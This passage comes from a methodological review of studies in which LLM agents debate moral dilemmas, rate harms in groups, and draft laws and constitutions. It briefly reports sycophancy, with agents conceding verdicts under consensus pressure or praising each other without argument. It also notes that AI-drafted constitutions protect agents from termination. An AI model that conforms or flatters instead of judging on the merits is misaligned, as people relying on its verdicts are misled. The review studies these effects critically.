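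If another agent blames the poster before GPT speaks, the score of that verdict rises to 2.22, and its probability rises from 27% to 9.21 / (9.21 + 2.72), or 77%. With Claude's coefficient of 0.03 instead of GPT's, the probability would stay at 27%.

In the parallel format, GPT gives its first answer before it reads the same opinion. If it blamed the other party, that verdict scores 1 + 2.12 = 3.12 in round 2 and the alternative scores 0.26, so GPT switches with probability 1.30 / (1.30 + 22.65), or 5%. The probability that GPT agrees with its colleague is therefore 77% if it reads the opinion before first answering, but 5% if it reads it afterward.

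The ranking of the models by inertia is more reliable than the size of the coefficients. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen added an interaction between inertia and conformity to their formula, it fitted the data better and Claude's inertia fell from about 1.5 to 0.9. "Conformity" is also too specific a name. The agents read each other's reasons along with the verdicts, so a model persuaded by good arguments would have just as high a coefficient as one that simply followed the others.

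### What each agent sees

An agent can only repeat its last verdict out of inertia if the harness shows it that verdict, and the source named in the prompt also matters. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) planted positions that a model had not favoured on a moral dilemma and attributed them to different sources. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted position in 91% of trials when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer, in 44% when the prompt attributed it to the user, and in 17% when the prompt attributed it to another AI. The effect is much weaker in newer models. For GPT-5.4, the gap between the model's "own" answer and another AI's was five percentage points.

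An agent that sees its earlier answers can reply to objections and continue a line of argument. Without them, it judges afresh each time but has no position to revise, so the exchange is hardly a deliberation. A reasonable compromise is to show the agent the record during the discussion, then ask for its final private verdict twice, once with the record and once in a new session without it.

Descriptions of the other agents need the same care. In *Who Convinced Whom*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that a stated track record shifted answers more than professional status did in all three small open models they tested. Neutral labels are safer unless the study is about status.

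Telling an agent that it will debate may change its answer before any discussion takes place. Asked alone, Gemini blamed the other party in about 27% of dilemmas and both sides in about 25%. In the first round of a parallel debate, before it had read any other agent's answer, it blamed the other party in about 51% and both sides in about 7%. The solo prompt differed in several ways, so the cause is uncertain, but a baseline for a debate should use the debate's own prompt. Otherwise this gap would be mistaken for an effect of discussion.

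### How many rounds

Agents change their positions mostly in the early rounds. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied debate panels whose answers could be right or wrong. One round removed nearly all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Batra and colleagues ran some debates for twelve rounds and found that agents who had disagreed converged quickly and then stayed in agreement.

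More rounds are worth running if the agents still have something new to say. When the limit is too low, verdicts are still changing in the last round, as may have happened in some of Deck and colleagues' Spanish-language groups. When it is too high, the agents repeat themselves. Recording a verdict after every round lets the researcher see which has happened.

Stopping at the first agreement, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen did, saves money but inflates the consensus rate. Two agents who ignored each other and had a 50% chance of matching in each round would match at least once in four rounds with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. The three pairs in the parallel debates above reached consensus on 83% to 91% of dilemmas. Real agents repeat themselves too much for this model to describe them fairly, but it shows that a high consensus rate is poor evidence that the agents listened to each other. Running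 every debate to a fixed length would show how many agreements last.

### Whether to ask for consensus

The standard prompt in the Reddit study made the correct verdict the "number one priority" and told agents not to change their verdicts just to agree. When a second version gave consensus and correctness equal weight, all three models changed their verdicts more often. The increase was largest for GPT, though it remained the least flexible. A third version made convincing the opponent the top priority.

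| Pair | No consensus: standard prompt | Equal weight | Convince the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

Consensus rose under the equal-weight prompt for two of the three pairs in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's counts, although they write that it did not. For GPT and Gemini, failures to reach consensus fell by more than half. A sentence about goals in the prompt can therefore produce agreement that the arguments did not.

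There are still good reasons to require consensus. The relief committee has one truck and must send it somewhere, and a study of such committees should include that pressure. But the group's decision is then weaker evidence of what its members accept. If the pressure is too strong, the transcript will show agents conceding the verdict while keeping their objections, or swapping positions with each other. Asking each agent for a private verdict after the vote reveals the first problem, as it did with the retired judge.

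### One model or several

When all the agents are copies of one model, any systematic difference between them must come from their prompts or their place in the discussion, so copies are the better choice for testing the effect of a persona or a speaking order. But the group may only repeat what the model would have answered alone, and this risk grows when one model plays every role in a larger institution, such as a constitutional assembly.

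*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compares the group's answers with the answers the model gives alone. The researchers put each yes-or-no question to the model alone at a temperature of zero and code its answer *y* as 1 for yes and 0 for no. They then calculate *p*, the share of agents in the group who answer yes. The match rate is the share of questions on which the group's majority gives the solo answer. A rate near 100% means that the discussion hardly ever changed the outcome. The Brier score is the average of (*y* − *p*)² over all questions, and it is zero if every agent always gives the solo answer. For example, if the solo answer is yes and two of three agents answer yes, the question counts as a match and adds (1 − 2/3)², or about 0.11, to the sum used for the average.

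Using different models produces more real disagreement, but some models change their answers less readily than others, and the group's verdict may just be that of the model that moves least. After parallel debates with GPT, the final verdicts of both Claude and Gemini largely resembled GPT's original ones. Nothing suggests that GPT had the better arguments. If one model's first answer predicts the final verdict whatever the others said, that is a sign that the group settled on the least movable model's view.

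A model's ability also affects whether it reaches consensus. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, changed its verdict more often (45%) than any other model Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested, but the changes did not bring it any closer to its partner's position. It failed to reach consensus in 28% to 31% of debates, about twice as often as the 70B version.

### Which personas

Personas give copies of a model something to disagree about. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, show how much of the variety among agents can depend on personas. They had 748 people, in groups of four, discuss a survival exercise called "Lost at Sea" and elect a leader, whose score on the exercise affected everyone's pay. They then built a matching LLM agent for each person. The groups were judging competence rather than norms, but the design problems are the same.

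Before the election, the participants rated their willingness to lead from 0 to 10. Among men in the groups with visible identities, the ratings had a standard deviation of 2.98. For GPT-4.1 mini agents without profiles it was only 0.50, so most gave nearly the same rating. Giving agents profiles matched to those men raised it to 1.33. With profiles and visible identities, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents elected the same leader as the human group in 46% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Without profiles, the match disappeared. Qian and colleagues conclude that demographic cues are necessary for the match, but the profiles also included answers about survival experience, leadership and appetite for risk, and any of these could have produced the match.

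Qian and colleagues gave their agents transcripts of human discussions instead of having them talk to one another. They had tried having LLMs write the discussions, but the conversations took courses that never occurred in the human ones. They report no figures for the difference, but it suggests that a group of agents standing in for people may reach a human-looking decision through a conversation that no human group would have.

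A persona can also fix the result in advance. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) cast twelve agents as the jurors of the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror persuades the other eleven to acquit. Each persona included biases, a speaking style, key arguments and, in most runs, a starting vote. In 17 of 18 runs, the jury did not reach the required unanimity. The jurors cited the evidence faithfully but rarely referred to what another juror had said.

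Ersoz then removed the starting votes in one set of runs, and in another told the jurors not to cling to their first instinct. GPT-4o averaged about one change of vote per run in every condition. Llama-4-Scout's average rose from 2.0 changes to 3.3 without assigned votes and 6.0 with the open-minded instruction. Ersoz attributes the contrast to GPT-4o's heavier training on human feedback, but the experiment cannot establish that, because it had only three runs per condition and the two models differ in many other ways. A safer conclusion is that including a verdict in a persona tests how well the model stays in character, so a researcher who wants to know what agents will choose should give them a background and let them form the verdict themselves.

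### Telling persuasion from pressure

An agent may change its verdict because it was persuaded or because it conformed, but it also might have answered differently if asked again anyway. Claude's first verdicts in the debates differed from the verdicts it gave alone on 22% to 29% of dilemmas, not far below the rate at which it changed its mind in debate. The comparison is rough because the prompts were not identical.

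Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, built the proper control. Five copies of GPT-4o answered difficult multiple-choice questions. Where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, always starting from its first answer:

| What the agent saw | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the others | 37.0% |
| The others' answers | 46.9% |
| The others' answers and reasons | 50.6% |

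Agents would have made most of the changes without any input from other agents. Of the answers that survived reconsideration, agents replaced 29% with another agent's answer when they saw only the answers, without reasons. Reasons added little to the total. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* similarly finds that reconsideration and visible labels explain most of the convergence. But both studies used questions with correct answers, and models differ widely in how often they change answers without any peer information. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. A moral study therefore needs its own control, with the same number of rounds but without the other agents' messages.

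Batra and colleagues included that control and added a condition that gave the reasoning without the answer. A third of their 2,400 questions concerned values and moral judgement. They used the margin log *p*(*Y*) − log *p*(*X*) to measure how far a message shifted an agent from its own answer *X* towards another agent's answer *Y*. Overall, the reasoning moved the margin more than the answer alone did, although the relative size of the two effects differed between models.

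This result need not contradict Hao and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Hao and colleagues measured what reasons add once the agent already knows the answer. Batra and colleagues deleted the line stating the answer, but an argument usually reveals its author's conclusion anyway. Anyone who reads the nurse's point that the hamlet would release the committee from its promise can guess how she will vote. To separate the argument's content from this social signal, the researcher could present the point as a consideration that nobody has endorsed, or attribute it to an agent who votes for the hamlet. If the argument still sways the farmer when it comes from the other side, its content is probably responsible. Batra and colleagues did a version of this swap in which they kept the text identical and told the agent that it had written the text itself, which substantially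 changed the text's influence.

The reasons agents write afterwards are weaker evidence. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had read the other agents' messages but had not yet written anything, and made them choose an answer. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the answer changes had already happened by then, compared with 22% of the changes made by agents reflecting alone. The explanation in the transcript therefore often came after the decision, but the argument the agent had just read may still have persuaded it.

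Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that agents cited more similar values as they reached agreement, but this doesn't show that arguments persuaded them. They labelled each message with up to five values, such as personal autonomy or empathy, and measured the overlap between two agents as the number of shared values divided by the number of distinct ones. In GPT and Gemini debates that ended in agreement, the overlap rose from 0.27 in the first round to 0.42 in the last. But the average across all rounds in which the two models agreed was also 0.42. An agent that switches ends up citing the values that usually accompany its new verdict, and this would happen whether an argument or mere pressure had changed its verdict.

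### Newer models

Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that their findings may not carry over to newer models, which reason at length before answering and have overtaken the ones they tested. The closest study to a repeat is Wang and Koch's, in which an agent judged each of 78 moral dilemmas, read arguments from three copies of itself with assigned positions, and judged again.

GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max held firm when two of the three opposed them. When all three opposed, the probability of the original answer fell by 0.38 for GPT-5.4 and by 0.13 for Qwen-3.7-Max, while GPT-5.4-mini became more confident. Qwen-3.7-Max was most confident with one ally and two opponents, even more than with three supporters. A formula that adds up opposing votes one by one, like the one for the Reddit debates, would not capture that pattern.

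These agents had all answered before hearing any other agent, and GPT-4.1 was also stubborn in that situation. The experiment therefore does not test the finding that matters most for design, that a model can be stubborn after its first answer and compliant before it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen have published their code, so a researcher planning a sequential discussion on a current model can run a few hundred dilemmas in both orders before choosing a format.

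## Comparing groups with single agents and counting the evidence

Putting the same question to agents working alone and to agents in a group is the most direct way to find out how discussion affects their judgements. Keshmirian and colleagues did this with six models: Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 and three from Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ). Each model working alone wrote a private argument about a dilemma and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each member of a pair or triad did the same after six rounds of discussion.

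In the main set of dilemmas, someone can harm one person to save others. A dilemma is personal if the harm is direct and impersonal if it is more remote. In one, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect other people with a deadly disease but has no legal way to stop him. In the personal version, the doctor considers poisoning the patient. In the impersonal version, the doctor considers pressing a hospital override that will automatically end the patient's life.

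### From a coefficient to a rating

A rating of 6 expresses more approval than a rating of 3, but not necessarily twice as much. Keshmirian and colleagues therefore used an ordinal regression, which relies only on the order of the ratings. For each step *k* on the scale, it models the odds that a rating falls above *k*:

log [*P*(rating > *k*) / *P*(rating ≤ *k*)] = *β* · *G* + *u*(*d*) + *v*(*d*) · *t* − *κ*(*k*)

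- *G* is 1 if the agent was in a group and 0 if it worked alone, so *β* is the effect of being in a group.
- *κ*(*k*) is a threshold, which is higher for the upper steps of the scale.
- *u*(*d*) is the general level of approval for dilemma *d*.
- *v*(*d*) · *t* allows ratings of a dilemma to drift over repeated presentations, numbered *t*.

The regression is called "mixed-effects" because *β* is one number for all the data (a fixed effect), while *u* and *v* differ from dilemma to dilemma (random effects).

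The group effect *β* was 0.31 across all dilemmas, 0.594 on the personal ones and about zero on the impersonal ones. The team's conference poster has a slightly higher figure for the personal dilemmas, 0.635. These coefficients are on a log-odds scale, like those for the Reddit debates, so 0.594 corresponds to an odds ratio of exp(0.594), or about 1.8. This means the odds of a rating above any given step of the scale were about 1.8 times as high in a group as with a single agent.

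The table shows how this changes the ratings of a hypothetical model. The top row gives its ratings when it works alone, and the bottom row gives them after multiplying the odds at every step by 1.8.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 3% | 2.9 |
| In a group | 12% | 23% | 21% | 13% | 14% | 11% | 5% | 3.5 |

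The average rises by a little over half a point, and the share of ratings above the midpoint rises from 20% to 31%. Most ratings still fall on the unacceptable side of the scale. The real data are similar in this respect, since the models' solo averages on personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 (GPT-4.1) to 3.56 (QwQ).

The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Group effect | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
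| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 |

With Gemma's odds ratio, the invented model's share of ratings above the midpoint would rise from 20% to 57%. GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three or more. The other models shifted significantly when paired with a second copy, and across all six models the shift was no larger in triads than in pairs.

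### What else changes when an agent joins a group

In one of the study's transcripts, two agents discuss a parent in an occupied country. An enemy doctor will kill both of the parent's children in experiments unless the parent hands one over. In their first four messages, the agents rate handing over one child at 2, 3, 4 and 5, and by the eighth message the rating is 6. In private afterwards, one agent gives 7 and the other 6. Neither agent argues against the other. After the first few messages, they mostly repeat the same sentences and praise each other's insight, and one of them keeps suggesting that the score may still be too low.

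A single agent that rewrote its own judgement six times might have climbed in the same way. The two conditions differ in more than the presence of other agents. The group prompt, unlike the solo prompt, sets consensus as the goal and invites agents to adjust their opinions if the arguments warrant it. Agents in a group also revise their answers several times and end with a long record in the prompt. A fair comparison therefore also needs the control that Hao and colleagues used, in which an agent reconsiders alone. Here, that agent should have as many rounds as the group and the same invitation to adjust.

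Keshmirian and colleagues ran a version of this test, which they call self-debate, in which a single model repeatedly criticized and revised its own reasoning. Their poster describes the test but gives no result. A secondary summary of their paper reports no significant shift, without an estimate. If the summary is right, this is good evidence that the other agents matter, with two reservations. A shift can miss significance because the test was small, so the comparison that matters is between the self-debating agent and the group. Also, a model told to criticize its own reasoning may shift less than one that simply thinks again.

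Another result from the study counts against repetition alone as the explanation. Pairs of copies of the same model shifted towards utilitarian ratings (0.29), but pairs of different models shifted away from them (−0.30). If rereading and rewriting were enough to raise the ratings, they should have risen in the mixed pairs too.

The team also told some agents to reason by rules and others to reason by outcomes. Between the first round and the joint result, ratings rose by 0.377 in pairs where both agents were told to reason by rules and fell by 0.323 in pairs with one agent of each kind. The team recommends mixing the two kinds to undo the utilitarian shift. The rise in the rule-following pairs has another possible explanation, however. An instruction can push an agent's first answer away from the model's usual view, and the answer may drift back as the conversation gets longer and the instruction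 loses influence. Having rule-following agents reconsider alone would test this.

### Three reasons for the same shift

Human groups also become more utilitarian after discussion, so it is tempting to conclude that the LLM groups shift for the same reason. To test this, Keshmirian and colleagues turned to the CNI model from moral psychology, which is named after its three parameters:

- *C*, sensitivity to consequences, is the probability that a person does whatever produces the best outcome.
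- *N*, sensitivity to norms, is the probability that a person who is not following consequences does what the norm demands.
- *I*, preference for inaction, is the probability that a person who is following neither does nothing.

If none of the three determines the response, the person acts. This happens with probability *w* = (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*). In a standard dilemma, where acting does the most good but breaks a norm, the probability of acting is *C* + *w*. It can rise because *C* rises or because *N* or *I* falls, and responses to this dilemma alone cannot show which parameter changed. The CNI model therefore adds three other kinds of case. The table starts from invented values of *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.5, then changes one parameter at a time. Each entry is the probability of acting.

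| Case | Formula | Start | *C* rises to 0.36 | *N* falls to 0.2 | *I* falls to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting does more good but breaks a norm | *C* + *w* | 40% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Acting does more good and respects the norm | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + *w* | 80% | 84% | 68% | 92% |
| Acting does less good and breaks a norm | *w* | 20% | 16% | 32% | 32% |
| Acting does less good but a norm requires it | (1 − *C*)*N* + *w* | 60% | 48% | 48% | 72% |

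All three changes look identical in the standard dilemma, but not in the third case, where breaking a norm does more harm than good. There, people who have become more sensitive to consequences are less willing to break the norm, while people who care less about norms are more willing. A hospital that wanted to use a group of agents would need to know which of these changes had occurred in the group.

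Keshmirian and colleagues report that the shift in human groups comes mainly from greater sensitivity to consequences, while the other two parameters stay about the same. The LLM groups had no common pattern. Llama 3.3 favoured the greatest overall good even when that broke a norm. Gemma 3 became more utilitarian only where the act stayed within the norms. Qwen3 and QwQ became more likely to act when acting brought a benefit, and Qwen2.5 hardly changed outside the personal dilemmas.

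The team describes GPT-4.1 as an "impartial" utilitarian. Impartiality is a concept from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, not a CNI parameter. The scale is a questionnaire that separates equal concern for everyone (impartial beneficence) from willingness to harm some people to benefit others (instrumental harm). A relief committee could send its truck to the camp because its members came to give strangers equal weight, or because a promise came to matter less to them.

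The evidence that the models differ is better than the evidence for any one of these labels. When the team pooled the models, only the second kind of case in the table shifted significantly (p = 0.045). The team reads this as the human pattern, but a weaker preference for inaction would also produce it, as the table shows. The profiles of GPT-4.1 and QwQ rest partly on p-values of 0.049 and 0.040. In the study's earlier figures, five of the six models accepted more instrumental harm in groups, but none showed a significant rise in impartial beneficence, and GPT-4.1 showed a significant fall. The published paper's abstract is suitably cautious, reporting "diverse profiles" and giving weaker norm sensitivity and greater impartiality as examples.

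Human groups also report less anxiety when they shift, perhaps because sharing responsibility makes a harmful choice easier to bear. A classifier labelled less of the language in the LLM groups' arguments as disgust (19%, against 39% for solo agents) and more of it as neutral. This is little evidence of what caused the shift, because an agent that has come to find an act more acceptable will write about it with less disgust, whatever changed its verdict.

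### A crowd of different models

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues also compared groups with individuals, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Their group consisted of five models: Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek's chat model. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, the models voted in private and, if they disagreed, debated for up to five rounds. By the end, they agreed unanimously on 94.7% of the dilemmas.

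The team measured how far the votes were from human preferences. For each of nine attributes, such as species, age and number of lives, they calculated an effect between −1 and 1. A species effect of 1 means that the voter always spares humans over animals, and 0 means that species makes no difference. The distance is the average of |*gₐ* − *hₐ*| over the nine attributes, where *gₐ* is the models' effect for attribute *a* and *hₐ* is the human effect. The distance was 0.209 for the private votes and 0.315 for the group decisions.

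The effect of species changed the most, rising from 0.61 in the models' private votes to 0.95 in the group decisions. The human effect is about 0.58. Todorov and colleagues call this change norm collapse. They argue that debate turns graded preferences into simple rules such as "always save humans". They do not claim that the group decisions were morally worse.

But the pooled figure of 0.61 combines very different individual effects: 1.00 for Grok, 0.92 for DeepSeek, 0.54 for Qwen, 0.48 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.14 for Llama. A majority vote among these models is more extreme than their average, even without any discussion. An effect of *g* corresponds to sparing the humans with probability (1 + *g*)/2, which gives 100%, 96%, 77%, 74% and 57%. If the models vote independently, at least three of the five spare the humans in 96.6% of dilemmas, which is an effect of 0.93, almost the same as the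 0.95 after debate.

This calculation is rough because the models probably tend to vote the same way on the same dilemmas, which would weaken the effect of taking a majority. Still, much of the apparent collapse on species could come from turning five votes into one decision, since Todorov and colleagues compare 5,000 individual votes with 1,000 group decisions. Comparing each group's decision with the majority of the same agents' private votes would isolate the effect of debate.

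The attribute with the largest distance, obedience to the law, also needs checking. According to the published effects, the models prefer to spare pedestrians who cross on red. Yet in a debate that the paper prints in full, four of the five models spare the law-abiding pedestrians and give their obedience to the law as the reason. The sign of the effect may be reversed, though one debate is not enough to establish this. If it is reversed, the overall distance would be about 0.13 before debate and 0.24 after it, so the models would start closer to people than the published effects imply, but still move away from them.

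Todorov and colleagues found that the odds of changing a vote were about 27 times as high for agents in the initial minority as for those in the majority. This could reflect conformity, but agents may also have been in the minority because their first votes were close decisions, which are more likely to change on reconsideration. Separating these explanations would require a control in which agents reconsider alone, which the study did not include.

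### How many observations is a group?

Five agents that have just talked each other into agreement do not provide five independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a study has *n* agents in groups of *m*, each rating has variance *σ*², and two ratings from the same group have correlation *r*. The sum of one group's ratings then has variance

*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*rσ*².

It follows that the average over all *n* agents has variance *σ*²[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]/*n*. Independent agents would give *σ*²/*n*. The correlated agents are therefore worth only as many independent ones as

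*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*],

which is the effective sample size.

If 165 agents are in 33 groups of five and the correlation *r* within groups is 0.8, the effective sample size is 165 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 165 / 4.2, or about 39. On a yes-or-no question that splits the groups evenly, a correlation of 0.8 means that two agents from the same group agree 90% of the time. A researcher who enters 165 into the statistical test will report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be. If every group is unanimous, *r* is 1 and the effective sample size is 33, the number of groups. Deliberation raises *r*, so the more agreement a discussion produces, the less each additional group member adds to the effective sample size.

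The simplest remedy is to make the group the unit of analysis, with one value for each, such as its decision or average rating. A researcher who needs the individual ratings can instead add a random effect for the conversation. Keshmirian and colleagues' regression has random effects for the dilemma but none for the conversation, so its standard errors are probably too small.

Their main result would remain significant after the correction. In the worst case, with groups of three in perfect agreement, the standard error would grow by a factor of √3. The estimate for personal dilemmas would then be 6.8 standard errors from zero instead of 11.7. GPT-4.1's effect would fall from 3.35 standard errors to 1.93, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The mechanism claims with p-values just below 0.05 would lose significance after even a small correction.

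### More runs or more models

Rerunning the same group at a temperature of zero adds almost no evidence, because each rerun reproduces nearly the same transcript. In the formula, fifty identical runs are a single group of fifty with *r* = 1, so their effective sample size is 1. Such runs also hide how close a decision was. A model that would send the relief truck to the camp in 55% of runs at a normal temperature may send it there every time at zero.

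Todorov and colleagues chose zero so that others could reproduce their transcripts, which is a sensible reason, and their variation comes from 1,000 different dilemmas. Those dilemmas reveal a good deal about how the five models behave together. But the paper treats the 5,000 private votes as independent draws, and as the researchers acknowledge, the resulting error bars leave out the differences between models. They also tested only one group of models, so they have a sample of one for any claim about how debate affects groups of LLMs in general.

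Higher temperatures and more dilemmas do not solve this problem. Suppose that the true group effect varies between models with standard deviation *τ*, and that a researcher tests *M* models with *R* runs each. If a single run has variance *s*², the average effect has variance

*τ*²/*M* + *s*²/(*MR*).

More runs shrink only the second term. In Keshmirian and colleagues' study, the six models' effects have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the standard error cannot fall below 0.4/√6, or about 0.16, however many runs are added. Halving that minimum would take 24 models.

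If each model counts as one observation, the six effects average 0.94, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.5 to 1.4) that excludes zero. This average is higher than the pooled effect of 0.594, which ignores differences between models, so neither number should be treated as the single size of the effect.

Even a count of six is generous, because three of the models come from the Qwen team and probably share training data and methods. If being in a group made no difference, all six models would shift in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If we count the four developers instead, the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. The study is strong evidence that these six models rate direct harm as more acceptable in groups, but much weaker evidence about models from other developers.

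## Letting agents write and vote on their own rules

In the experiments so far, agents chose among options that a researcher had written, such as a rating from 1 to 7, one of five verdicts or one of four principles for distributing income. Agents that draft norms themselves can produce ones that no researcher would have listed. But their norms are free text, so the researcher has to decide afterwards what the agents chose.

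Suppose the relief committee writes a standing rule for its truck. One group adopts "Food goes where it feeds the most people, unless the committee has given its word", and another adopts "The committee keeps its word, unless people will starve." A coder who goes by the opening words will label the first rule utilitarian and the second deontological. A coder who applies both rules to the original case will reverse the labels, because the truck goes to the hamlet under the first rule and to the camp under the second.

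### From proposal to category

The agents start by proposing rules. The researcher decides whether they write from scratch or amend an existing text, how many rules each may propose, and whether they see one another's drafts first. The agents may then debate the proposals, though some studies skip this step. Other studies add a "secretary" agent that merges the drafts into one text, so the secretary also helps write the rules.

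Agents vote either by picking one proposal or by accepting or rejecting each clause. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey of 52 multi-agent designs, 68% of which let one agent decide or used plurality voting, where the proposal with the most votes wins. If ten agents each propose a rule, a rule can win with two votes if the other eight votes go to eight different rules. A plurality winner therefore may not be a norm that most of the group accepts.

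The researcher then classifies the texts. Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions*, which predates LLMs, divides a statement into up to five parts: whom it applies to, whether they must, may or must not act, the action, the conditions, and an "or else" that says what happens to violators. A statement with all five parts is a rule. A statement without the "or else" is a norm, in a narrower sense than the one used here, and one that also lacks the "must", "may" or "must not" is a shared strategy. The boundaries are not always clear. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) argues that, outside routine behaviour, people can always assume some "or else", even if none is written down.

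To check the labels, two coders classify the same texts independently. Cohen's kappa then corrects their rate of agreement, *p*ₒ, for the rate expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Many researchers now have an LLM do most of the coding. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, mostly by missing a real effect. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where human coders agreed. Current models probably label better than those tested, but hand-coding is still a safeguard that takes little work. With only 100 human labels and no LLM labels, the false positive rate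 was about 10%.

### Laws written for points

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave agents four cases about AI policy, including a self-driving car collision and a symphony composed by AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, justified it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. An agent earned 10 points if its law won and 5 if the vote ended in a tie. Some groups consisted of five copies of one open model, and others of ten different models.

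The mixed groups held 120 votes. DeepSeek-R1's laws won 21 of them and Llama 2's won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. Another 30 votes produced no winner. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they show whose drafts attract votes under this scoring system, not necessarily which laws the agents judge best.

The scoring rewards agents for backing their own laws. If every agent votes for its own law, each round is a tie and each agent earns 5 points. If one law wins each round and ten agents win equally often, each agent averages 1 point per round. In groups made up only of Llama 2 agents, the agents voted for their own laws 87% of the time, while no model in the mixed groups did so more than 44% of the time. Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models reduces self-voting. But the mixed groups also had ten agents rather than five, which would cut self-voting from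 20% to 10% if agents voted at random.

Group size fully explains another of their contrasts. They measured the share of possible links between voters and proposers that the votes filled, which was 0.25 in same-model groups and 0.11 in mixed groups, and took the higher density as a sign of denser endorsement. But *n* agents with one vote each fill *n* of the *n*(*n* − 1) possible links, a density of 1/(*n* − 1), whatever they vote for. That is 0.25 for the same-model groups of five and 0.11 for the mixed groups of ten.

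Two LLMs that also played the game, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, then assigned every law, justification and vote to one of ten themes, such as justice, legality or harm. Their agreement with human coders on a 10% sample ranged from κ = 0.61 to 0.84. Justice was the most common theme. It accounted for about 40% to 60% of the labels in mixed groups and often over 70% of the proposals in same-model groups. But a theme describes a law's vocabulary more than its content. For example, a law that makes carmakers compensate crash victims and one that exempts them could both appeal to justice. Hota and Jokinen acknowledge that they did not separate distinct proposals from rewordings of the same one, so their results are weak evidence of which norms the groups converged on.

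### Constitutions for an AI nation

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) looked more closely at content. In 40 sessions, agents drafted a constitution for a nation of AI agents in a virtual world. In each session, one model played every role: an Idealist, a Pragmatist, a Libertarian, a Communitarian, a Global Digital Rights Expert and a neutral Secretary. Half the sessions also included an authoritarian called the Hegemon. The debaters drafted articles alone, reacted to an anonymized pool of drafts and made final arguments. The Secretary then wrote the constitution, and the debaters voted on each clause.

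The 40 constitutions contain 627 clauses. The Secretary drafted these clauses before the vote, so they are not a record of what the groups approved. Objections were rare, though, except from the Hegemon and the Libertarian.

The constitutions share a core of eight provisions. The five main ones are freedom from arbitrary termination, the integrity of an agent's identity, a guaranteed minimum of computing resources, special protection for vulnerable agents, and a ban on subjugating another agent's consciousness ("digital slavery"). The other three appear in roughly 88% of sessions: due process, a ban on irreversible environmental harm, and a ban on deceptive or deliberately opaque designs. Part of this agreement comes from the prompt, which required protections for vulnerable groups and "red lines" that nobody may cross.

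The coding also affects how common a provision seems. All 40 constitutions prohibit digital slavery, but only 12 clauses, or 2%, carry that label. The coders gave each clause only one label, and most of the clauses that mention digital slavery got a different one.

Beyond the core, the models differed widely. Z-AI's GLM-4.5-Air devoted 50% of its clauses to cognitive autonomy and expression, compared with 12% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. DeepSeek and Gemini devoted about 20% to red lines and harm, compared with about 8% for Mistral and GLM. When the two researchers independently coded 100 clauses into the 11 themes, they agreed on 64. Chance would produce about 10% agreement, so κ = (0.64 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.60. Coding errors could easily produce a gap of a few percentage points between models, but they are unlikely to produce one as large as the gap between 12% and 50%. However, GLM's figure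 comes from only four sessions, and clauses from the same session are not independent.

The models did not always play their assigned personas. GLM's Hegemon voted against 94% of the clauses, but the Hegemons played by Mistral and by Elephant Alpha, a model from an undisclosed developer, approved every clause. Ricaud and Galushko describe this as sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter or agree. These two Hegemons had made cooperative proposals before they read anyone else's, so the models had never taken on the role and were not giving in to pressure from the other agents. Even where the Hegemon did object, the constitutions covered the same themes as those written without it.

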